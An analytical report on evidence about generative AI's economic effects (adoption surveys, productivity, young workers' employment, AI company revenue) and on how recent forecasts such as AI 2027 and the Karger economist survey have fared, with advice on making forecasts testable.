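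Other business surveys give far higher figures because they sample different firms. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey of 2,473 owners who had attended a Goldman Sachs training programme. Owners who sign up for business training are probably keener than most to try new tools. Only 18% of the owners who used AI had fully integrated it into their main operations.

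### How much do people use it?

The Real-Time Population Survey also asks workers how much AI helps them. To estimate the time saved, Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, ask people who used AI for work in the previous week how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. The other figures on hours and weekly use come from the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

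| American workers aged 18 to 64 | Late 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI for work in the previous week | 28.2% (August) | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which AI helped | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved | 1.4% | 2.2% |

If users work average hours, AI now helps them during about 16% of their working time, up from about 15% in late 2024, so most of the growth in AI-assisted hours has come from new users. The exact share of work hours that AI assists is uncertain. The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) gives a range of 1% to 7% for late 2024.

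Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, used a larger version of the survey to study particular tasks. They questioned 13,920 workers between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten tasks that a government database ranks as most important for their occupation, then marked which ones they did and which of those they regularly used AI for. In four out of five occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks had adoption rates above 50%, and none exceeded 70%. People who do the same task in the same job often differ in whether they use AI at all.

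This variation is hard to explain by what the technology can do. Equitable Growth's column on the same research, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), reports that a common measure of exposure to AI predicts that 61% of medical secretaries would use it, but only 16.8% do, perhaps because of privacy rules. Special education teachers use it at about twice the predicted rate. People with at least six months' experience use AI for more of their tasks, which suggests that newer users will do the same as they learn. However, people who find AI especially useful may have started earlier, in which case later users may not catch up.

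Surveys of workers can miss AI that runs without a person operating it. In September 2025, Appel and colleagues reported that businesses handed Claude tasks to complete automatically in 77% of their use of Anthropic's programming interface, which lets a company's software send requests to Claude directly, compared with about half of use in ordinary Claude chats. A company that processed a million invoices this way might add only one engineer to a survey's count of AI users.

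### From faster work to finished products

Some experiments have found large gains on individual tasks. Frey cites a study of customer-support staff in which an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average. Novices gained much more, and the most experienced staff gained little. Such gains on individual tasks often lead to smaller gains in the finished product or service.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (reported in "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?", MIT Sloan, September 2026). Under Amdahl's law, releases would rise by about 30% if writing code were 36% of the work behind a release and became 2.8 times faster, while planning, testing and review stayed the same. AI may also write longer code or save changes more often,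 in which case coding activity overstates the real gain. Downloads are a separate problem, because people have limited time to try new software.

Large companies show a similar gap between use and profit. In "The state of AI in 2026", McKinsey (August 2026) reported that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Agents carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. But the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it had no obvious reason to play down the benefits. Some companies may have started too recently for agents to affect a full year's profit.

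*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence from management, a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% said their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on either productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. A later round, held between May and July 2026, added Canada, Mexico and South Africa. American firms reported the highest adoption in that round.

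American executives surveyed by the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond are more positive and report productivity gains. But *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) finds that measured gains lag behind the ones executives perceive. The gains seem to come mainly from new products and higher demand rather than lower costs. Executives could be too optimistic, or they could be noticing improvements before these show up in the accounts, and one survey isn't enough to tell which.

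### Productivity in the national figures

The most thorough official review so far is *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). Four economists at the Federal Reserve Board wrote it, expressing their own views, and finished most of the analysis in June 2026. They found AI's effects easiest to see in investment and prices. Companies have sharply increased spending on data centres, and demand for memory chips and other equipment has been large enough to raise overall inflation.

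Carollo and colleagues found only small effects of AI on productivity. American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they conclude that the rise mostly began before generative AI spread and probably has other causes. They still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects, and that most of the change is yet to come.

Frey is more pessimistic. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025, but he prefers a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder during a boom. By that measure, labour productivity grew by only 0.2% over the year. Such adjustments are estimates, and one year's figure is weak evidence about a technology that few firms use intensively.

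Workers' own estimates of the time AI saves them suggest that its effect on productivity should be small. They reported saving 1.8% of total work hours in May 2025 and 2.2% in May 2026. That increase would add about 0.4 percentage points to productivity growth over the year if employers turned all the extra time into output, and nothing if workers took longer breaks instead. American productivity growth often varies by more than a percentage point from one year to the next, so a gain of this size could easily go unnoticed. Unrecorded spending on reorganisation, as in the J-curve, could hide it further.

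Comparing industries might reveal an effect that is hard to see in national totals. In a study of Europe and the United States, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that productivity had recently grown faster in industries that used more AI, by a similar amount in both. They do not claim that AI caused this. Industries such as software often adopt new tools early, and their productivity was already growing quickly before ChatGPT. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, also links AI to higher productivity, but the result became less robust when the economists changed their assumptions about when AI had become widespread.

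### Young workers and the search for job losses

The strongest evidence that AI has reduced employment is for people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied ADP payroll records for millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, and compared workers within the same firm so that one company's bad year would not look like an effect of AI. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

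The gap has since grown. In an August 2026 update, "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...", Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimate that employment among young workers in the most exposed jobs is 19% below that of their peers. Even a gap this large may not be visible in national employment figures. If people aged 22 to 25 held 8% of all jobs, and a fifth of those jobs were in the most exposed occupations, losing 19% of these exposed jobs would reduce total employment by 0.3%. The reduction would be smaller if some of the young people found other work.

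The decline may have causes other than AI. It began around the time ChatGPT appeared, when few employers could have reorganised work around it. Interest rates were rising, and technology companies were cutting staff after hiring too many during the pandemic. Comparing workers within the same firm removes some of the effect of these pressures, but it doesn't account for any tendency of firms under pressure to cut junior programmers first.

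Remote work is another possible explanation, because many of the jobs most exposed to AI can also be done from home. New staff learn partly from the colleagues around them. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais, in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023), found that software engineers who sat near their teammates received about a fifth more feedback on their code, an advantage that mostly disappeared when the offices closed. If beginners are harder to train remotely, employers may prefer experienced people whether or not they use AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a similar pattern after they excluded jobs that people can do from home. This suggests that remote work is not the whole explanation, but the test is weaker for the jobs most exposed to AI because it excludes many of them.

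Studies of the whole labour market have mostly found little:

- Martha Gimbel and colleagues of Yale's Budget Lab, in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), found that the mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and that the change had started before ChatGPT.
- Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found in 2025 that unemployment had risen less among the workers most exposed to AI than among the least exposed.
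- Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to government records. Users saved about 3% of their time, but their pay and hours did not change measurably.

All three use data from before companies widely adopted AI agents, so they cannot rule out losses in 2026. More recent work has not found large losses either. Bick and colleagues studied Europe and the United States and found no clear link between an industry's use of AI and changes in its employment. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of the owners who used AI said it had not changed the size of their workforce, while 6% had cut jobs because of it and 5% had added them. The Bureau of Economic Analysis associates AI with a shift towards younger and less educated workers, the opposite of what the Stanford team's findings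 suggest. The Bureau compared industries rather than occupations, so the two results could both be correct if exposed industries hired young people for different jobs.

The gap for young workers is probably real, but nobody has established how much of it AI caused. The evidence against large job losses across the economy is stronger.

### What AI companies earn

Revenue also measures use, because companies pay more when they use AI more heavily, including for automated work that surveys of employees miss. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025 ("OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says", Sherwood News, 2026). In September 2026, unnamed sources put it at nearly $70 billion ("OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B", Axios, 2026). Anthropic's annualized revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July 2026, according to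 a single source ("Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says", Reuters, August 2026).

These figures are unaudited, and they are annual rates rather than a year's actual sales. A company that earned $5 billion in its latest month could report a rate of $60 billion even if it had earned only $30 billion over the previous 12 months. User numbers are equally hard to check. By OpenAI's own count, ChatGPT went from 400 million weekly users in February 2025 to 800 million that October.

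Still, only enormous errors could cancel out growth this fast. OpenAI's revenue rate more than tripled in roughly nine months, while the share of Americans using generative AI rose by about a tenth between late 2025 and May 2026. Some of the difference comes from customers abroad and new paid products, but much of it probably comes from businesses and programmers who use AI far more heavily than a typical worker.

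But revenue doesn't measure how much customers gain from AI. A company that pays for an AI experiment and then abandons it adds to revenue without producing anything. AI start-ups also use investors' money to buy a lot of computing from larger AI companies. And revenue is still small compared with the whole economy. The reported annualized revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic add up to about $135 billion, less than half a percent of American GDP, even though many of their customers are in other countries.

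### Why small effects fit both views

People who hold the fast view can fairly point out that AI has spread faster than computers or the internet did, and that spending on it is growing faster still. They can also say that national statistics are the wrong place to look for the early stages of an intelligence explosion, which could take place inside one company, as in *AI 2027*, without moving GDP. But the number of users does not prove that a transformation has begun, since computers were also common in offices for years while productivity grew slowly.

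The gradual view explains the pattern of use better. Many people use AI a little, few use it for most of their work, and the gains in writing code are larger than the gains in finished software, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. However, a small effect after four years doesn't show that later effects will be slow, because a technology that eventually grows explosively would also have small effects at first. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) contrasts the "limited signs of broad-based transformation" in output and employment with the strong reaction of financial markets to news about AI. Investors are betting on later years, so they could be right even though the current figures are small.

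Workers' estimates put the share of work hours saved by AI at 2.2% in May 2026, up 0.36 percentage points from a year earlier. If the share keeps rising by that amount each year, it will reach about 3.3% by May 2029. If it doubles every year instead, it will reach about 17%. The current level is consistent with both paths, so the recent growth rate is more informative. The share grew by about a fifth in the latest year, which is much closer to the slow path, while AI companies' revenue grew several times over. Neither figure fully measures how much AI is changing the economy, because workers' estimates leave out most automated use and revenue includes spending that may never produce anything.

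## What do forecasters now predict, and how have recent forecasts fared?

Most economists expect AI to become much more capable by 2030 without making the American economy grow much faster. The best evidence is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey that Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and 14 co-authors ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests.

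The survey took about eight hours, and only 3% of the economists and AI experts the researchers contacted completed it. The economists who took part were younger and less often cited than the invited group as a whole, and only two came from a list of famous economists such as Nobel Prize winners. Giving more weight to under-represented groups changed the results little, but it cannot correct for a greater interest in AI among people willing to spend a day answering questions about it.

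### Forecasts with and without rapid progress

The researchers described three levels of AI capability for 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses all freelance programmers and paralegals, cuts years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

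AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios described what AI could do, and respondents had to judge how widely people would use it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters were a little more sceptical, giving slow progress a 45% chance and rapid progress 13%.

The table gives the economists' median forecasts. The growth rates are averages over five years.

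| Measure | Recent value | 2030 | 2030 if progress is rapid | 2050 | 2050 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Total factor productivity growth per year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 63% | 61% | 59% | 58% | 55% |
| Wealth owned by the richest 10% of households | 71% | 73% | 75% | 75% | 80% |
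| Work hours in which generative AI helps | 3% | 10% | 24% | 40% | 62% |

Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected unemployment of only 6%, but they expected many more people to stop looking for work. The researchers attribute about 10 million lost jobs by 2050 to AI in that scenario. AI experts expected faster growth, with a median of 5.3% a year for 2050 in the same scenario. No group's median came near the lowest threshold for explosive growth, although some AI experts gave figures above 10%.

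Economists most often explained the small effects by citing the decades that electricity, cars and computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of power and chips. These are good reasons to expect little by 2030, but they are less convincing for 2050, 20 years after robots could work in any factory. Karger and his co-authors suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on past data, which the survey displayed prominently.

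The last row of the table is an early test of the forecasts. In the worker survey from the previous section, the share of work hours in which AI helped rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in May 2026. At that pace it would reach about 12% in 2030. That is close to the 13% that economists expected with moderate progress, and half of what they expected with rapid progress. The comparison is rough because the economists saw a lower estimate for 2024.

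### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about the economy?

A single growth forecast combines a belief about what AI will be able to do with a belief about how that will affect the economy. Suppose two economists both expect 2% growth without rapid AI progress. One sees a 10% chance of rapid progress and thinks it would bring 7% growth. The other sees a 50% chance but thinks it would bring only 3% growth. Both forecast average growth of 2.5%, although they disagree about how likely rapid progress is and how much it would raise growth.

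Conditional forecasts reveal such differences. If everyone assumes the same level of AI, any remaining disagreement must concern its effects, including how fast it spreads. The overall forecast is then roughly

*g* = *p*₁*g*₁ + *p*₂*g*₂ + *p*₃*g*₃,

where each *p* is the chance of a scenario and each *g* is growth in that scenario. The economists' median growth forecasts for 2030 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. Weighted by their average odds, these give 2.5%, the same as their overall forecast.

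The researchers used this structure to divide the variation in the economists' forecasts by source. For growth in 2030, about 84% of the variation came from each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16.1% came from disagreement about growth within a given scenario and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would happen, so the economists disagreed far more about AI's effects than about its progress.

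The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite from published forecasts. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Ten are between 0.07 and 1.5 percentage points, two are between 2.5 and 3, and the last two are 18 and 30. People who work on AI tend towards the high end. Dario Amodei, for example, has suggested 10–20% growth.

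The ten low estimates are not fully independent of one another. The European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund both adapted Daron Acemoglu's method, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model used his figure for the share of exposed tasks that firms could profitably automate. The highest estimate comes from Epoch AI's GATE model and is not quite a forecast, since the model's lead author, Ege Erdil, said he did not personally expect 30% growth in the United States over the next decade.

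Anton Korinek's work supports Cunningham's explanation. In 2023 he and two colleagues estimated that AI would add 2.8 percentage points to growth. A year later, his model with Donghyun Suh gave 18 points because it assumed a more powerful kind of AI that automates all work.

Cunningham and the survey can both be right, because the published forecasts Cunningham compares assume very different levels of AI, whereas the survey held the level fixed. The survey result also partly follows from the economists' modest expectations for growth under rapid progress. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. The difference between 7% and 20% changes the overall growth forecast by only 0.13 percentage points if rapid progress adds one point to growth, but by 3.6 points if it adds 28.

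Some of the disagreement about effects may also be disagreement about AI, since two people could imagine different things when they read the rapid scenario. But the two expert groups' forecasts further support the survey's conclusion. Economists put the odds of moderate or rapid progress at 61% and AI experts at 62%, yet under rapid progress economists forecast 3.5% growth for 2050 and AI experts forecast 5.3%.

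### Anthropic's three scenarios

In September 2026, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published a model from Anthropic's research institute that turns assumptions about AI into growth, wages and unemployment. They attached no probabilities to its three scenarios:

- In the modest scenario, AI does or assists 4% of tasks by 2030, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). GDP is 1.6% larger than it would be without AI, and growth is less than half a percentage point faster.
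- In the substantial scenario, GDP is 8.3% larger. The economy grows at twice its normal rate, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).
- The extreme scenario is the one that Coyle cites, with growth of 15.4% a year. In it, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP is 32% larger.

The rapid growth in the extreme scenario comes from companies using AI for office work on a huge scale within four years, and does not require an intelligence explosion. Faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030 in all three scenarios, and the model leaves out advances in robotics. The evidence on diffusion makes such rapid adoption the weakest part of the scenario.

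Korinek and his colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various tasks, how widely people would use it and how much it would raise productivity. When they put the median answers into the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario, which would add about 1.6 percentage points a year to growth if the gain were spread over five years. Yet members of the public in Karger's survey, who forecast GDP directly, expected growth of only 2.4% a year to 2030, the same as in recent years.

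The samples differed, but the contrast suggests that a forecast depends heavily on what people are asked to predict. People predicting GDP probably start from past GDP and adjust it a little, while those predicting AI's abilities may forget obstacles that the model also leaves out, such as recessions and political resistance. Neither method has a long enough record to show that it works better.

Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity gains were growing. In the model, however, the scenarios hardly diverge before the end of 2027, so GDP will be a late indicator of which one is unfolding.

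### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares results from 2025 with predictions that 421 people made about a year earlier. Most had found the survey through the newsletter or X account of the website AI Digest. They were unusually optimistic about AI's abilities as a group, since half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

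| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
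| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though OpenAI's o3 model made some of them easier by raising the best FrontierMath score to 24% while the survey was open. The revenue forecast was far too low. The survey had given an outdated starting figure, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have produced only $19 billion. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so predicting next year's benchmarks well does not show who is right about the following decade.

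SWE-bench Verified, the one benchmark where forecasters expected too much, may have been a flawed test of their predictions. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, The Decoder reported in "OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on". A system that solved every problem except those roughly 82 would score only about 84%. Reaching a forecast score of 88% would then have required some lucky or memorised answers.

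Expert panels have predicted slower progress on AI benchmarks than has occurred. In "What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research..." (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. These experts' forecasts are also the ones policymakers are most likely to hear.

One wrong assumption can have a similar effect. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published an influential forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, which assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. A retrospective by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the actual rate at 200%, according to a reader who quotes it in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement, and 200% to a 243-fold one. Cotra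 had relied mainly on a study of an image-recognition task where researchers had already made the easy improvements. She had also said that she was less sure about algorithmic progress than about any other part of her forecast. She later came third among Epoch AI's 421 forecasters.

### Is *AI 2027* on schedule?

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) scores AI 2027, the best-known forecast of fast AI progress. The scenario's own authors graded it in early 2026, estimating for each numerical prediction how fast the world was moving relative to the scenario. A development that took a year when the scenario allowed six months would have a pace of 0.5.

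They put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of the scenario's. At that rate, the 21 months from the scenario's publication to the start of 2027 become 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 become 51. The scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

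The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. METR's measure of task length grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph published with the scenario. That graph contained an error, and growth was 1.04 times the pace of a corrected curve.

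The lowest score was for the most important quantity in the scenario, how much AI speeds up AI research, which advanced at 17% of the predicted pace. In a discussion in the newsletter Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo and Lifland said they had overestimated this speed-up at the start. They had written *AI 2027* before METR published its trial with experienced programmers.

A made-up example shows why the choice of starting point matters. Suppose forecasters thought AI sped up research by 20% in April 2025 and predicted 50% for early 2026, but now believe the true figures were zero and 25%. Measured from the original estimate of 20%, the speed-up grew by 5 points, or 17% of the predicted 30-point gain. Measured from the corrected estimate of zero, it grew by 25 points, or 83% of that gain.

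Their explanation is reasonable, but the low starting point still counts against the forecast because it delays the feedback loop the scenario depends on. They cannot measure the speed-up directly, and the AI Futures Project told a reader that it wished it had better estimates.

Later results are also mixed. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would reach $55 billion in annualized revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation in 2026. OpenAI's reported revenue rate had passed $55 billion by September, but the company was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters (September 2026) in "OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports". One version of the scenario's model also predicts that AI will complete three-week coding tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, which may be impossible to check because METR's current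 tests are unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours.

### Forecasts of job loss and automation

Few forecasts of mass job loss have reached their deadlines. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Ten years later, American employers had about 20 million more people on their payrolls. Frey and Osborne had estimated which jobs machines might be able to do, though many people read their figure as a forecast of job losses.

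Recent claims about automation have shorter deadlines. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Companies started using agents, but more than 80% of the executives in the international survey described in the previous section reported no effect on productivity over three years.

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, after both deadlines, so his prediction was slightly too early even for his own company. His May 2025 warning about entry-level office jobs covers a period of up to five years, so it can't be proven wrong before 2030.

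Some companies also relied on AI too soon. The Swedish payments firm Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 its chief executive said that cost-cutting had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again.

### Does capability arrive early and everything else late?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, has suggested that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. The 2025 results partly support him. Forecasters predicted benchmark results well but overestimated public concern about AI. Some had expected job losses to alarm voters by the end of that year.

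Revenue is the main exception, because it grew faster than even optimistic forecasters expected. *AI 2027* is a different kind of exception, because some of its predicted dates for new capabilities were too early. Whether capabilities arrive earlier or later than expected depends partly on which forecast they are compared with.

The pattern in older forecasts fits better. Forecasters overestimate changes that require organisations to reorganise, but a company can buy AI without reorganising. Most of these scores cover only one year, though, which is too short to show how long reorganisation will take.

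Good scores for 2025 also provide little evidence about the most dramatic part of the fast view. Second Thoughts argued that fast and slower forecasts do not differ much until strong AGI arrives. Lifland expects useful evidence before then, but worries that it will be hard to interpret and so will not change people's minds.

### Can forecasters grade themselves?

The *AI 2027* forecasters graded their own predictions, so they had an obvious interest in a good grade, and their choice of method affected it. They averaged the results by category. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given a higher grade of 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%, because seven of them concerned computing power and most of those were on schedule. The grade is easier to trust because the forecasters chose the less flattering method and published their data.

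Their verdicts on written predictions are harder to check. They had predicted that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs and make substantial changes on their own. They judged this "fairly accurate" because agents had become more independent, though they admitted that agents were not used much through chat. Another grader could reasonably have marked half of the prediction wrong. They also noted that one prediction about how companies train models was already true when they made it.

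The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, has graded its own predictions since 2018. Of 69 forecasts, mostly for the following year, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Its success rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly correct forecasts. Independent judges found rates close to 48% for some much longer-range forecasts, but the report's predictions may have been bolder.

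*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) gives an outside grader's judgements on a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. Of eight major predictions, it rates three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The prediction rated wrong was that freely available models would fall far behind. The grader stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, so readers can check whether later grades follow the same rules.

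Karger's survey should be easier to grade, because most of its economic questions can be checked against official statistics. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare the groups' accuracy as the results come in. The first main deadline is 2030, when the data should show whether economists or AI experts were closer on growth. A panel of experts will still have to judge which of the three scenarios best matched AI's abilities.

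## How can a claim about transformative AI be written so that it can fail?

In November 2026 the commentator Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, argued that people who predicted rapid gains in AI's abilities had been right, while the growth and job losses that others predicted had not arrived. He asked how much longer everyone would have to wait. That question can be answered only if a forecast states beforehand what would count as a transformation and when it should happen. Most claims about transformative AI are much vaguer than *AI 2027*, which could be graded because many of its predictions were numbers with dates.

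### Turning a warning into a test

Amodei's warning that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years is more specific than most, but it can't fail as worded, because "could" is compatible with any outcome. "Displace" is also ambiguous. It might mean that the jobs disappear, or only that AI takes over some of the work while employers give young staff other work to do. There is also no government count of entry-level white-collar jobs.

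A testable version needs a quantity that somebody already measures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes yearly averages of employment by age and occupation, so one proxy is the share of Americans aged 20 to 24 who work in managerial, professional or office jobs. Using a share rather than a count keeps a drop in the number of young people from looking like a loss of jobs. The claim also needs a threshold, such as a 40% fall from the 2024 level. That is slightly less than half, to allow for displaced workers who find similar jobs. Amodei's five years end in May 2030, so the claim could reasonably be tested against the 2030 average.

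Someone also has to decide how to judge the forecast if the Bureau changes its list of occupations or a pandemic closes offices for a year. The forecaster and a critic could name that person now. They would then have a resolution criterion, which is a written rule, with a date and a data source, for deciding whether a forecast came true.

The fast view is also hard to test because it measures its timeline from the point when AI automates AI research. If AI companies still employ human researchers in 2040, the view will not have failed. People who hold it therefore need to give a date for the automation of research as well as for its effects.

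### Why the rival view's odds matter

A forecast can meet all these requirements and still not help anyone choose between two views, because both may expect the same result. Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change someone's mind. Suppose that either the fast view or the gradual view is right, and that *p* is the probability someone gives the fast view before seeing the result. If the result has a chance *a* under the fast view and *b* under the gradual view, the new probability of the fast view is

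*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The table starts from a probability of 30% for the fast view.

| Chance of the result under the fast view | Chance under the gradual view | Fast view if the result occurs | Fast view if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 34% | 26% |
| 60% | 5% | 84% | 15% |

The result is equally likely in both rows under the fast view, but less likely in the lower row under the gradual view. Most benchmark scores resemble the upper row, because both sides expect them to rise.

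The gradual view can take the same form. "AI's effects will unfold over decades" is too vague to test, but a supporter could predict that American workers will report that AI saves them less than 8% of their work hours in the May 2029 round of the Real-Time Population Survey. The figure was 2.2% in May 2026. By May 2029 it would still be well below 8% if it kept rising by the latest yearly increase, and well above 8% if it doubled every year. The prediction could also name an economist to choose the closest replacement if the survey ends or changes its question.

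Suppose supporters of the gradual view gave this prediction a 90% chance and supporters of the fast view gave it 50%. Someone who thought the fast view was 30% likely to be right would lower that to 19% if the prediction came true and raise it to 68% if it failed. These odds are illustrative, and getting both sides to state real ones is usually the hardest part.

### The workshop that found no disagreement

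In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop. Its participants included Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*; Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*; and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They looked for near-term predictions on which the two sides strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint essay and revised it with Kapoor, Larsen, Narayanan, Kokotajlo and Lifland. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

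About half of the essay is about policy. Both sides, for example, want independent audits of AI companies and think governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. The table lists the main forecasts.

| Joint forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Largely on course |
| Before strong AGI, AI will spread gradually | True so far, by workers' own reports of use |
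| Before strong AGI, AI will mostly be a tool and will not work alone for long periods | Doubtful, but "long" has no definition |
| At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably | Cannot fail, because it only says "may" |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Open |
| In early 2029 the world will look much as it did in 2025, and people will still do most jobs | True so far |
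| In early 2029 AI will not be able to discover new science independently | Probably false already for mathematics |
| AI will be at least as important as the internet | Too early to judge, and the essay gives no measure |

The joint essay's benchmark forecast has done well even on ARC-AGI-3, a test designed to be hard for AI, but low scores would not have refuted it because the essay only called mastery of the test "possible". ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. The best AI score was about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed, according to the ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026) in "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3".

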